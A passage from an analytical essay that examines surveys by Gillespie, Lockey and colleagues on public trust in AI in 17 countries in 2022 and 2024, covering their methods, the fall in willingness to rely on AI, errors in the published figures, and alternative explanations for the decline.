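# Steven Lockey's findings on the decline of public trust in AI after ChatGPT

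## The surveys before ChatGPT and how they measured trust

In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) compare surveys they ran in 17 countries just before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and two years later. In the second survey, people were less willing to rely on artificial intelligence, less likely to see it as trustworthy and more worried about it, while the share who reported using it at work had risen sharply.

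Steven Lockey, the second-named author, is a management researcher who studied broken trust before he turned to AI. His doctoral thesis, completed at Durham University in 2017, examined the role of emotions when a company loses its customers' trust and tries to regain it, with Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as the main case. He also worked on policing and police wellbeing before joining the University of Queensland's business school in August 2019, according to the university's staff profile, *Dr Steve Lockey*. By 2025 he was a research fellow at Melbourne Business School. Nicole Gillespie, a professor of management who studies trust in organisations, also moved from Queensland to Melbourne Business School, where she is now Chair of Trust, according to the school's *Nicole Gillespie*.

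Gillespie is the more senior of the two and the first author of the survey reports. Lockey is the first author of some of the academic work based on the surveys, including Lockey and Gillespie (2025), a chapter on the 2022 data in *Trust in AI*. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* names both as leaders of the 2025 study. The findings are joint work, so it would be wrong to credit them to Lockey alone.

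KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, has been a partner and funder. Gillespie held the KPMG Chair in Organizational Trust while she was at Queensland, and the grant attached to that chair funded the 2022 survey along with an Australian government grant. The project page, University of Queensland and KPMG's *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, credits the university team with leading the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. However, Ali Akbari, whom the page lists among the KPMG advisers, is also the report's fifth author. KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne funded the later survey, and the team states that it did the research independently.

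KPMG advises companies on how to manage AI, so it gains from the message that trust is low and that good governance will raise it. The University of Queensland's *Trust issues* (2021) presented the early results as a roadmap for organisations that want to build trust. Such advice deserves more suspicion than the survey percentages. It is harder to see how KPMG's interest would distort the trend over time, since the same partnership reported a rise in trust in 2022 and a fall two years later.

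### From one country to seventeen

The programme began with a survey of Australia alone in 2020. A five-country study, conducted in 2020 and published in 2021, covered more than 6,000 people in Australia, Canada, Germany, the UK and the USA. The next survey, the 2022 wave, is the baseline for everything after it. It covered 17,193 people in 17 countries in September and October 2022, and the results were published in early 2023. It kept the original five countries and added Brazil, China, Estonia, Finland, France, India, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea.

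The team chose countries that lead their regions in AI activity, which leaves out most of the poorer world. The sample averaged about a thousand respondents per country. If the pooled figures weight countries equally, Estonia, with under one and a half million people, counts as much as India, which has about a thousand times as many. When the reports give a percentage of "people", it is better read as the average of 17 national results than as a share of humanity.

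Respondents in the 2022 wave came from online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take surveys. Quotas for age, gender and region kept each national sample close to the make-up of the population. People who rarely go online were still unlikely to be included, and they may well feel differently about AI.

The questionnaire gave a definition of AI and then assigned each respondent at random to one of five use cases:

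- AI systems in general
- AI in healthcare
- AI in human resources, for example in hiring
- AI in public safety and security
- the recommender systems that suggest products or content to consumers

The questions about trust then referred to that use case, and respondents answered on seven-point or five-point scales.

Survey respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than AI in human resources. Because they were randomly assigned to answer about one use case, the gap cannot come from the two groups being different sorts of people. But splitting a country's thousand respondents among five use cases leaves only about 200 for each. A simple random sample of 200 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, compared with three for the full thousand. Panel samples are not simple random samples, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Statements about one use case in one country therefore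 need more caution than statements about the country as a whole.

The headline trust figure is an average over five use cases that the researchers chose. If they had replaced one of the five with another that scored ten points higher, the average would have risen by two points without anyone changing their mind.

### Trust as willingness, trustworthiness as belief

In everyday speech, "I trust it" can mean "I think it is good" or "I would put myself in its hands". The surveys separate the two, as research on organisations usually does, and define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system because one expects it to work well. Their questions cover two ways of being vulnerable, which Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues describe in *A survey of over 17,000 people* as relying on an AI system's decisions and recommendations and sharing information with it so that it can function. The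 comparison over time uses willingness to rely.

Perceived trustworthiness is a belief about the system, and it has two parts. One is the system's ability to produce accurate output and be helpful. The other is whether it is safe and ethical to use, including whether it is secure, fair and respectful of privacy. In the 2022 wave, people had noticeably more faith in the ability of AI systems than in their safety, security and fairness.

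Belief in trustworthiness usually runs higher than willingness to trust, because relying on a system exposes a person to its mistakes, while holding a favourable opinion of it does not. A job applicant can think that a screening program is fairly accurate on the whole and still not want their own application to depend on it. The gap also arises because the belief combines two ratings, one for ability and one for safety and ethics. An applicant who rates the program six out of seven for ability and four for safety and ethics gives it an average of five, on the favourable side of the scale, but a doubt about privacy alone can make that applicant refuse to hand over any data.

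The results also depend on where the researchers draw the line on each scale. A seven-point scale of willingness has a neutral midpoint, and the headline figures count people who choose it as negative. The University of Queensland's *Australians lack trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that 72% of people in the five-country study "don't trust" AI, a figure that includes everyone who was undecided. But when the reports give the share of people with confidence in universities or governments to develop and govern AI, they count "moderate" confidence as confidence. So the 76 to 82% who had confidence in universities, research institutions and defence organisations in 2022 cannot be compared directly with the figure for trust in AI. It is much safer to compare answers to the same question between countries or years.

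### Attitudes in late 2022

Across the 17 countries, 39% of respondents were willing to trust AI. The other 61%, whom the authors call wary, were ambivalent or unwilling. About half of all respondents felt worried about AI, though many of them also felt optimistic or excited. In Brazil, 82% were optimistic and 47% worried, so at least 29% were both.

Eighty-five percent of respondents believed that AI would bring a range of benefits, but only half thought that the benefits outweighed the risks. Cybersecurity was the top concern, and 73% were concerned about the risks of AI overall. Most (71%) thought regulation was necessary, while 39% thought existing rules and laws were enough to make AI safe to use.

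Even so, people preferred some AI involvement in managers' decisions to a human deciding alone, as long as the human kept at least half of the control. The most popular splits were 75% human and 25% AI, and 50% each. Among employees asked about trusting AI at work, 48% were wary, compared with 61% for AI overall.

While 82% of respondents had heard of AI, about half were unclear about how and when it was being used. Some 68% reported using common applications that contain AI, and 41% did not know that it was a key part of those applications. The October 2022 baseline therefore records attitudes from a time when much of the public had little experience of knowingly using AI, two months before millions of people were typing questions to a chatbot that was plainly AI.

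Within countries, trust varied with age and education. In Australia, 42% of Millennials and Generation X were willing to trust AI, compared with 25% of older people, and 42% of graduates were willing, compared with 27% of people without a degree. Differences between countries were far larger. The table gives figures for eight of the 17 countries, taken from the country findings published alongside the main report in *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2023).

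| Country | Willing to trust AI | Accept AI | Say benefits outweigh risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 67% | 95% | 81% |
| Brazil | 56% | 87% | 71% |
| Germany | 35% | 76% | 42% |
| Australia | 34% | 55% | 44% |
| Canada | 32% | 56% | 42% |
| France | 31% | 65% | 40% |
| Estonia | 26% | 73% | 42% |
| Finland | 16% | 63% | 44% |

The study emphasizes the divide between Western countries and the emerging economies of Brazil, India, China and South Africa, and the top two rows show this divide. In each of the lower six rows, between 40 and 44% of people think the benefits outweigh the risks, yet willingness to trust ranges from 35% in Germany to 16% in Finland, the lowest of all 17 countries. A more negative view of the balance between benefits and risks therefore doesn't explain why Finns are so unwilling to trust AI.

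Finns' lack of trust does not seem to come from fear or ignorance either. Fewer than 40% reported feeling fearful or worried, well below the 68% of French respondents who were fearful. 57% said they understood AI and when it was in use, more than in other Western countries. The authors suggest that Finland differs from its European neighbours because of its early national AI strategy and its investment in public education about AI. That would explain why Finns report understanding AI better, but it does little to explain their lack of trust. People who know more might also be more careful about what they rely on, but across the whole survey, better educated people were more trusting.

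Language may be part of the explanation. Finland and Estonia both combine low trust with fairly high acceptance, and their languages are closely related, so their words for being willing to rely on something could be stronger than the English ones. This is only a guess, but comparing countries by their percentages is unreliable in general, because people in different places read the same question differently and vary in how readily they choose the ends of a scale. Comparing Finland in one year with Finland in another largely avoids the problem, since the wording and the way people answer stay roughly the same. The differences between years are therefore better evidence than the international ranking.

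In China, 45% of respondents were worried about AI, close to Australia's 47%, but the share willing to trust it was twice as high as in Australia. Worry and trust are separate measurements, and a rise in one does not by itself imply a fall in the other.

### The rise from 2020 to 2022

The 2022 wave also let the team measure change for the first time, since the earlier study had surveyed five of the same countries in 2020. The team could compare trust, awareness and use of AI, views on whether laws and safeguards were adequate, and confidence in the bodies that develop and govern AI. University of Queensland and KPMG report that trust rose in all five countries. Awareness of AI and its use in common applications also rose, but views of the safeguards and confidence in the institutions did not improve.

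The published headline figures give a rough idea of the size of the rise. In 2020, 72% of people across the five countries were unwilling to trust AI or undecided, leaving 28% who were willing. In 2022, 35% were willing in Germany, 34% in Australia and 32% in Canada. Australians were the most distrustful of the five nations in 2020, so probably no more than 28% of them were willing then, and a gain of about six points or more looks likely. This estimate compares two separate reports, so it holds only to the extent that their questions and mix of use cases were alike. The team also found that trust rose.

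In these five countries, trust had been rising from a low level until just before ChatGPT appeared, so the later fall did not continue an earlier decline.

Familiarity could explain why trust rose from 2020 to 2022, as people noticed and used AI more, but it fits the next two years poorly, because use then grew much faster and trust fell. The rise also fits poorly with the authors' own model, in which confidence in laws and institutions is the strongest influence on trust, because people's opinion of safeguards stayed flat while trust rose. However, this evidence is limited to two readings from five rich Western countries, and the programme has no readings from before 2022 for the other twelve countries.

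## What changed between 2022 and 2024

The 2024 wave surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. It included all 17 countries from the 2022 wave, and Gillespie and colleagues compare the two years only in those countries.

### How the comparison works

The 2024 wave drew a new sample, again of about a thousand people per country from online panels. The comparison is therefore a repeated cross-section. It can show that fewer Brazilians were willing to rely on AI, but not which Brazilians changed their minds or whether those people had started using chatbots.

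The 2024 wave randomly assigned participants to one of four use cases: AI in general, healthcare AI, human resources AI and generative AI, which produces text or images on request. The 2022 wave did not include generative AI, so the comparison uses only the other three. This makes the comparison fairer but excludes the kind of AI that changed most between the two waves.

Generative AI could still have influenced the 2024 answers. The team had changed its definition of AI, and the new one lists "content" among the things AI systems produce, followed by examples that begin with generating text, images and videos. Respondents assigned to AI in general therefore read about chatbot-like systems just before saying how far they would rely on AI. Any change in the answers may come partly from this wording and partly from a real change in what people think of when they hear "AI". Separate trends for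 each use case would help to distinguish these effects, but the published figures combine all three use cases.

The team also added and removed questions between the waves. Where a scale had changed, they recalculated scores from the questions that were the same or "substantively similar" in both years. The reported fall in trust covers willingness to rely on AI but not willingness to share data.

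Gillespie and colleagues used a looser test for changes over time than for differences between countries. Both had to reach p < .001, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear by chance less than once in a thousand times if there were no real difference. Differences between countries also had to account for at least 3% of the variation in people's answers. The researchers did not apply this second condition to changes over time, reasoning that even small shifts between repeated surveys can reveal a trend in the population.

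With two groups of similar size, 3% of the variation corresponds to a gap of about 0.35 standard deviations. If answers on the seven-point reliance scale have a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is a plausible guess, a change would need to be about half a point to meet the 3% condition. The average fall in willingness to rely was 0.3 points, so it would probably have failed, as would the falls in every country except Japan, Brazil and Germany. That is a reason not to call the change a collapse. But a fall of 0.3 points can still mean that nearly one person in ten has stopped being willing to rely on AI, which is a large swing in public opinion for two years.

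### Less reliance and more worry

Willingness to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% across the 17 countries, with declines in 12 of them. The share of people who saw AI systems as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, with declines in 13 countries. Worry about AI rose from 49% to 62%, with increases in 15 countries. The share who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 50% to 41%, with declines in 15 countries.

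The table gives average scores for six countries, chosen to include exceptions. The scales run from 1 to 7, except for worry, which runs from 1 to 5. The last column is the percentage of employees who reported using AI at work.

| Country | Willing to rely | See AI as trustworthy | Worried | Benefits outweigh risks | Use AI at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.0 → 3.3 | 4.5 → 4.4 | 2.8 → 3.1 | 4.3 → 4.0 | 49% → 51% |
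| Brazil | 5.0 → 4.4 | 5.4 → 5.1 | 2.6 → 3.2 | 5.0 → 4.4 | 77% → 85% |
| Israel | 4.2 → 4.0 | 4.9 → 4.4 | 2.5 → 3.0 | 4.4 → 4.1 | 51% → 60% |
| USA | 4.2 → 3.9 | 4.7 → 4.4 | 2.6 → 3.0 | 4.0 → 3.7 | 37% → 66% |
| South Korea | 4.1 → 4.1 | 4.7 → 4.6 | 2.8 → 3.0 | 4.4 → 4.4 | 51% → 67% |
| Finland | 3.4 → 3.4 | 4.4 → 4.1 | 2.4 → 2.9 | 4.1 → 3.7 | 56% → 57% |
| All 17 countries | 4.3 → 4.0 | 4.8 → 4.6 | 2.6 → 3.0 | 4.4 → 4.1 | 54% → 67% |

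Willingness to rely on AI fell most in Japan, from 43% to 21%, yet people there rated AI's trustworthiness almost as highly as before. In Israel, the share who saw AI as trustworthy dropped from 68% to 52%, while willingness to rely on it fell only slightly. Finns were no less willing to rely on AI than in 2022, but they were more worried and considered it less trustworthy.

South Korea is the clearest exception. Willingness to rely on AI held steady there, and it was the only country where excitement about AI grew, from 57% to 75%, though worry also rose slightly. In China, average worry fell slightly, from 2.6 to 2.4, but willingness to rely on AI fell from 5.3 to 4.9.

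Gillespie and colleagues found no clear difference in these trends between the 13 advanced economies and the four emerging ones. People in the emerging economies still trusted AI more on average, but their trust also declined.

Sampling noise is easy to check for a single country. In Brazil, willingness to rely fell from 67% to 53%. Three of the five use cases in 2022 leave roughly 600 of the country's thousand or so respondents, and three of the four in 2024 leave about 770. If the samples were random, the standard error of the difference would be

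√(0.67 × 0.33 / 600 + 0.53 × 0.47 / 770) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points.

The 14-point fall is therefore about five standard errors. Panel samples are not random, but even if the true error were 50% larger, the fall would still be about three and a half standard errors, enough to pass the team's test. For all 17 countries combined, the nine-point fall is more than ten standard errors.

A bigger problem is anything that could have shifted everyone's answers in one wave, such as a different mix of panel members or the new definition of AI. If the panel had simply become gloomier, its answers should have been gloomier throughout, but the share who thought AI needed regulation was 71% in both years, and South Koreans grew more excited. The new definition is harder to rule out as a cause of the rise in worry, because worry rose almost everywhere.

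### No growth in expected benefits

The benefits people expected from AI were unchanged in most countries between 2022 and 2024, with small increases or decreases in five. There was little room for an increase, since 85% already expected a range of benefits in 2022. The comparison also leaves out generative AI, where new benefits would be easiest to see.

Concern about risks rose in nine countries and fell in none. In the Netherlands the share of people who were concerned rose from 67% to 85%, and in Germany from 65% to 79%. This increased concern seems to be the main reason fewer people judged that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. The share who did fell most in Brazil, from 71% to 44%, and India, from 72% to 55%. Excitement fell in 11 countries, with the largest drop in France, from 58% to 35%.

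Opinions of existing laws and safeguards hardly changed on average. Gillespie and colleagues note that fewer people saw them as adequate in nine countries, including Germany, where the share fell from 41% to 31%, but improvements elsewhere, notably in South Korea, offset this. People attached more importance to assurance mechanisms, which are practices meant to show that an organisation uses AI responsibly, such as human oversight and independent audits. The share who would be more willing to trust AI if such mechanisms were in place rose from 72% to 80%.

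People felt they understood AI no better in 2024 than in 2022, rating their understanding at 2.6 out of 5 on average in both years. The share who did not know that social media platforms use AI was 44% in 2022 and 46% in 2024.

### More use at work

The share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%, and the share who used it in their own work rose from 54% to 67%. Employees' own use rose most in the USA, Canada, the UK and Australia, from 34–37% to 58–66%.

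The figure for organisations probably overstates the growth, because the team changed the question. In 2022 employees could answer yes, no or don't know. In 2024 they rated the extent of use on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted every answer above "not at all" as use. Someone who knew of one colleague with a chatbot might have said no in 2022 and "to a small extent" in 2024. Across all 47 countries, 30% of employees chose "to a small extent". If the share was similar in the 17 countries and all of those people would have said no to the older question, the 2024 figure would be a little over 40%, a much smaller rise from 34%. This is the lowest estimate, and the true figure is probably between it and the published one.

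The team also measured employees' own use of AI "slightly differently" in the two waves. The published percentages count any use, however rare, so they cannot show how much of the growth came from daily users and how much from people who tried AI once or twice.

Employees' trust in AI for work fell too, though less uniformly. The average fell from 4.5 to 4.3 out of 7, and Gillespie and colleagues call the decline meaningful in 10 of the 17 countries. In Brazil the share of employees who trusted AI at work fell from 77% to 56%, and in Japan from 43% to 27%. In the USA, where use grew a great deal, the average rose slightly, from 4.1 to 4.2.

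### Why the headline figures went up

The headline figures of the two surveys appear to show that trust in AI rose rather than fell. The share of people willing to trust AI went from 39% in the 2022 wave to 46% in the 2024 wave. It went from 34% to 42% in the UK and from 16% to 25% in Finland.

The 2024 figure covers 30 more countries than the 2022 figure, including some with high trust, such as Nigeria (79%) and Egypt (71%). These additions explain little of the change, because the 17 original countries average about 45% in 2024.

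The change in use cases doesn't explain it either. In 2024, 44% of people were willing to trust generative AI, close to the average, so adding it made little difference. The 2022 headline figure included public safety AI and recommender systems, which the comparison leaves out. In the 2022 survey, 52% were willing to rely on AI across the three shared use cases, compared with the headline 39% across all five. The two omitted use cases could explain that gap only if about 20% of people were willing to trust them, which seems too low for systems as familiar as shopping and film recommendations.

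The choice of questions makes the puzzle harder to solve. The headline figure for 2024 combines questions about relying on AI, sharing data with it and trusting it directly, while the comparison over time uses only reliance. People are generally more willing to share data with AI than to rely on it (57% against 48% for healthcare AI in 2024), so the headline figure should be slightly higher than the reliance figure. In the 17 countries, the headline figure was higher in 2024, at about 45% against 43%, but 13 points lower in 2022.

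A change in scoring may explain why the share of people classed as ambivalent dropped from 32% in the 2022 headline results to 19% in 2024, a suspiciously large change for the middle of a scale. Suppose someone answers seven questions with 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3, where 4 is neutral. If researchers average the answers, they get 4.1 and may class the person as ambivalent. If they count each answer separately, the same person adds three answers to "willing", two to "ambivalent" and two to "unwilling". Switching from averaging to counting would therefore shrink the middle group and enlarge both ends.

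The share willing to trust AI rose from 39% to 46%, and the share unwilling rose from 29% to 35%. Even taken at face value, these headline figures show a net gain in trust of only one percentage point.

The pattern across countries also fits a change in scoring. The next table compares the headline percentages with the average scores for willingness to rely on AI, which do not depend on the cutoff between "willing" and "ambivalent".

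| Country | Headline: willing to trust | Matched average: willing to rely |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 26% → 47% | 4.1 → 4.0 |
| Finland | 16% → 25% | 3.4 → 3.4 |
| UK | 34% → 42% | 4.1 → 3.7 |
| Australia | 34% → 36% | 3.9 → 3.5 |
| Canada | 32% → 34% | 4.0 → 3.6 |
| France | 31% → 33% | 3.9 → 3.5 |
| China | 67% → 68% | 5.3 → 4.9 |
| Brazil | 56% → 55% | 5.0 → 4.4 |
| Germany | 35% → 32% | 4.2 → 3.6 |

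The headline share of people willing to trust AI rose most in Estonia and Finland, where willingness to rely on it barely changed, and fell only in Brazil and Germany, where willingness to rely on it dropped most. This pattern would be expected if new scoring had raised the share in every country despite a real decline. Estonia is the clearest case, because it is hard to see how the share willing to trust AI could have nearly doubled while average willingness to rely on it slipped from 4.1 to 4.0. Estonia's 2024 average on the full trust scale, which includes questions about sharing data, was also 4.0, the midpoint.

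A change in scoring probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If it moved 13 points out of the ambivalent group and split them evenly, the 2022 headline figure would have risen from 39% to about 45% under the newer method, still six or seven points below the 52% willing to rely on AI. Dropping two use cases could account for the rest if about 36% of people were willing to trust AI in those uses, which is plausible, but the questions about sharing data should have had the opposite effect. Gillespie and colleagues do not mention the 39% where they report the fall in trust, so part of the gap remains unexplained.

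The matched figures are the better evidence of the trend because they use the same countries, the same use cases and nearly the same questions in both years. The averages fell along with the percentages.

### Errors in the published figures

In a few places, the text of the 2025 report does not match its country-by-country results. The text gives the average worry in 2022 as 2.4, while the table at the back gives 2.6. The 17 country averages in that table also come to 2.6, so worry rose by about 0.4 points, not 0.6.

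The text also describes significant increases in the importance of assurance mechanisms in all 17 countries, but the table shows a decrease in Brazil, from 5.9 to 5.6. The overall average for 2022 also looks wrong. It is listed as 5.0, but the mean of the country averages is 5.3. Using 5.3 would halve the overall increase from 0.6 to 0.3.

According to the text, people's self-rated knowledge of AI increased in four countries, including China, but in the table China's score fell from 3.5 to 3.1. The Netherlands, which is not among the four, rose from 2.0 to 2.4 and would fit better. The column headed "awareness" of AI in common technologies seems to give the share of people who were unaware of it, so Japan's change from 36% to 47% is a decline in awareness.

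A second copy of the report by Gillespie and colleagues has the same conflicting figures for worry and the same table entries for Brazil and China, so these faults are not limited to one file. They do not affect the main results on trust. The country averages for willingness to rely, perceived trustworthiness and the balance of benefits and risks agree with the published totals in both years.

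## How the authors explain the fall, and how well their data support it

Gillespie and colleagues think experience with AI lowered trust. After 2022 many people began using AI tools, mostly general-purpose chatbots, and learned both what they could do and where they failed. A chatbot may present an invented quotation or legal case as fact, an error called a hallucination. Someone who has caught one is likely to be more careful with the next answer. The authors suggest hype gave way to a more realistic view of AI, and call the change at work a "healthy recalibration". They offer this as the likely explanation but do not claim to have shown it.

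They add that ambivalence is normal in the early years of a powerful and disruptive technology, before standards, norms and regulation have caught up. They also warn against treating richer countries' lower trust in AI as a deficit, since it may be reasonable caution about poorly governed systems, in which case some of the fall does not need correcting.

Some results from the 2024 wave fit this account. More than half of employees (56%) said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Employees who trusted AI less were more likely to check its output and consider its limitations, as expected if their trust were more considered. However, 66% of employees had relied on AI output without evaluating it. The surveys did not measure how reliable the systems were, so they can show that people became more cautious, but not that their trust became better judged. Showing that would require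 comparing trust with the performance of AI, which was improving over the same two years.

### How use can rise while trust falls

In both 2022 and 2024, people had more faith in AI's ability than in its safety. In the 2024 wave, 65% thought AI systems could provide accurate output and a helpful service, while 52% thought them safe and ethical to use. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports this gap in all 47 countries. An office worker can find a chatbot good at drafting emails and still worry about what happens to those emails, or about how such tools will affect jobs and elections.

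Trust also seems to matter little to whether employees use AI. The team modelled how often employees used it in organisations that had adopted it, controlling for several other influences. An increase of one standard deviation in AI literacy was associated with 0.46 standard deviations more use, compared with only 0.05 for trust. Of the 27% of employees who never used AI at work, 58% said it was not helpful, required or used for their work, and only 12% said they didn't trust it. So about 3% of all employees avoided AI at work at least partly because they distrusted it. Nearly half of employees worried about being left behind if they did not use AI, which is a reason to use it even without trusting it.

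This explains how high use and low trust can exist together, but it does not explain why trust fell, because the same gap existed in 2022.

### Did experience lower trust?

In the 2024 wave, people who used AI more also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.48. This neither confirms nor rules out the authors' explanation that experience with AI lowered trust, because people who already trusted AI may have used it more. For example, a keen user's trust could fall from 6 to 5 out of 7 after a year of seeing AI hallucinate and still be higher than that of a sceptic who never uses AI and stays at 3.

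Comparing users with non-users in each wave would help but could still mislead. The people who used AI in 2022 were probably more enthusiastic than those who took it up later, so average trust among users could fall simply because less enthusiastic people had joined them. Surveying the same people twice would give the best evidence.

Overall, people's self-rated knowledge of AI was the same in both waves, but this is only weak evidence against the authors' explanation. The survey measured whether people felt informed about AI and understood when it was in use, and a person can discover that chatbots make things up without feeling better informed. Self-rated knowledge rose by half a point or more on the five-point scale in both Brazil and Estonia, yet willingness to rely on AI fell steeply in Brazil and hardly at all in Estonia.

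The explanation is harder to reconcile with the three use cases in the comparison, which do not include generative AI. In 2024, only 18% of the people who answered about healthcare AI and 21% of those who answered about human resources AI said they had any experience with it. Few people can therefore have lost trust in these systems through disappointing experiences of their own.

Trust probably fell for healthcare and human resources AI, which most people had never knowingly encountered, as well as for AI in general. If the whole fall had come from the third of respondents who answered about AI in general, their willingness to rely on it would have had to drop by about 27 points to produce a nine-point fall across all three groups. In the whole 2024 wave, 45% of people trusted AI in general, 42% trusted human resources AI and 52% trusted healthcare AI. A 27-point drop would suggest that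 in 2022 people trusted AI in general far more than healthcare AI, which seems unlikely. Bad experiences with chatbots may have damaged the reputation of AI as a whole, but that is a different explanation from people learning the limits of the tools they use.

The team could test more directly whether hallucinations drove the decline. Hallucinations are failures of accuracy, so if they were the cause, ratings of AI's ability should have fallen more than ratings of its safety and ethics. The published comparison combines both ratings into a single score for perceived trustworthiness.

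### A test across countries

If using AI makes people less willing to rely on it, willingness should have fallen most in the countries where use grew most. The published averages allow a rough check. The table shows the changes in each country between 2022 and 2024, starting with the country where employees' use of AI rose most. Both trust measures run from 1 to 7.

| Country | Employees using AI (percentage points) | Willingness to rely on AI | Trust in AI at work |
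|---|---|---|---|
| USA | +29 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Canada | +24 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Australia | +23 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| UK | +23 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Netherlands | +18 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| France | +17 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Estonia | +16 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| South Korea | +16 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| South Africa | +12 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Singapore | +10 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Germany | +9 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Israel | +9 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
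| Brazil | +8 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| India | +7 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| China | +4 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Japan | +2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Finland | +1 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

In the six countries where use grew most, willingness to rely on AI fell by an average of 0.38 points. It fell by the same amount in the five countries where use barely grew. The fall was largest in Japan, which had almost no growth in use, and average in the USA, which had the most.

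The correlation across all 17 countries, with x as the change in use and y as the change in willingness to rely, is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²] ≈ 0.18 / √(1,082 × 0.72) ≈ 0.01.

Under the authors' explanation, we would expect a clearly negative correlation, and this one is practically zero. But it is based on only 17 countries. Leaving out Japan changes it to about −0.20, and leaving out Finland instead changes it to +0.18. If the countries were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.5 to +0.5, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

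The averages don't follow individuals, and each change can be off by up to 0.1 points because it is the difference between two rounded figures. The measure of employees' AI use leaves out what people do at home. A comparison between countries would also miss anything that lowered trust by a similar amount everywhere, such as a worldwide change in AI's reputation.

The result for trust in AI at work fits the authors' explanation less well. The correlation with growth in use is about +0.75, so trust held up best where use grew most. The correlation is about the same among the 13 advanced economies alone, so it doesn't come only from countries such as India and China, where use was already too high in 2022 to grow much. This assumes that the team asked comparable groups of employees in both years. Experience of AI should be most direct at work, and the pattern there fits growing familiarity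 better than disappointment. It could also be that employees took up AI more readily in countries where they still trusted it.

### The four drivers of trust

Gillespie and colleagues also have a more general model of why some people trust AI more than others. They fitted it to the answers of 46,524 people in the 2024 wave using structural equation modelling, a method that estimates several relationships at once and allows for measurement error. The model has four drivers:

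- Institutional: believing that laws and safeguards are adequate, and having confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI (0.62)
- Motivational: expecting benefits from AI (0.23)
- Knowledge: AI training, understanding and confidence in using AI (0.11)
- Uncertainty: concern about AI's risks (−0.08)

A person one standard deviation higher on the institutional driver scores 0.62 standard deviations higher on trust, if the other drivers are equal. Trust here includes perceived trustworthiness. It predicts acceptance of AI, with a standardised coefficient of 0.43. The model accounts for 79% of the variation in trust and 72% of the variation in acceptance.

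That 79% is very high for a survey of attitudes, partly, perhaps, because the questions overlap. One safeguard question asks respondents whether there are enough safeguards to make them "feel comfortable" with the use of AI, which is close to asking whether they trust it. Someone who likes AI will probably give favourable answers to both. The model also pools all countries, so the coefficient partly reflects differences between places such as India, where trust and ratings of safeguards are both high, and Finland, where both are low. It may not predict how trust in Finland would change if Finns thought better of their laws.

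Even if the model is correct, it does not explain the fall well. Expected benefits, self-rated knowledge and opinions of safeguards were all flat on average. Of the drivers in the published comparison, only concern about risk clearly changed, rising by up to 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and it has the smallest coefficient, 0.08. If concern about risk has a standard deviation of about one point, the model predicts that a 0.2-point rise would lower trust by 0.2 × 0.08, or 0.016 standard deviations. Willingness to rely fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, if the earlier guess of a 1.4-point standard deviation is right. Concern about risk would then account for less than a tenth of that fall.

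The remaining possible explanation is a drop in confidence in the organisations behind AI, such as governments and technology companies. This confidence is part of the strongest driver of trust, and the team also asked about it in 2022, but the published comparison omits it. Because opinions of safeguards stayed flat, confidence would have had to drop by more than half a standard deviation to explain the whole fall in trust. A smaller drop could still have contributed, and publishing the figures for both years would show whether it did.

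In the model, people who know more about AI trust it more. This is also in tension with the authors' explanation that trust fell because people came to know AI better. Both can be true if the survey's knowledge questions mostly capture confidence in using AI, while experience teaches people about its errors. But then "AI literacy" covers two things that push trust in opposite directions, and the surveys mainly measure confidence.

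### Other explanations

News coverage could have lowered trust in systems that people had never used, and in many countries at once. It would therefore explain better than direct experience why trust fell for healthcare and human resources AI, and why the fall was not linked to growth in use. In 2024, 64% of people were concerned that bots or AI-generated content were manipulating elections, and few of them can have based this concern on first-hand experience. But the published results do not show how much AI news respondents followed.

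Trust in AI could have fallen because people's idea of AI changed, perhaps encouraged by the team's new definition, even if nobody changed their opinion of any particular system. This is less likely to affect answers to the healthcare and human resources questions, because respondents read a description of the system first. If trust fell as much for those two as for AI in general, a changed idea of AI would be a poor explanation.

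**Harm from AI** is close to the authors' own explanation but includes harm to people who never chose to use AI. In the report, an average of 43% of those asked had experienced or observed each of 13 harms, ranging from 55% for loss of human interaction to 31% for bias. The team asked only people with experience of their assigned use case, roughly 37% of the sample. There are no earlier figures to show whether harm had become more common. Reports of harm were slightly more frequent in emerging economies (46%) than in advanced ones (40%), although trust was much higher in the former. Harm therefore does not explain the differences in trust between countries, though it could still have lowered trust within them.

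**Declining trust in institutions** is the explanation closest to Leibner's argument in the opinion article *Trust Is the Missing Ingredient in the AI Revolution* (2026). Leibner argues that people distrust the intentions of technology leaders more than the technology, and that AI is compounding a loss of trust that began long before it. A long decline alone cannot explain why trust in AI rose between 2020 and 2022 and then fell. The article's main figure, that 70% of people in 28 countries hesitate to trust someone who differs from them, covers a single year and concerns trust between people.

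The 2024 wave has some evidence that employees had become less confident in how their own organisations handled AI. Their ratings of how well their organisation supported and governed responsible AI use fell in nine of the 17 countries. In Finland the share of favourable answers fell from 52% to 41%. But, at least in 2024, the team put these questions only to employees of organisations that used AI, and that group had grown quickly. Ratings may have fallen because newer adopters had fewer rules in place. The falls also don't match those in trust at work, since ratings of organisational support rose slightly in Japan, where trust at work fell most.

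### The remedies

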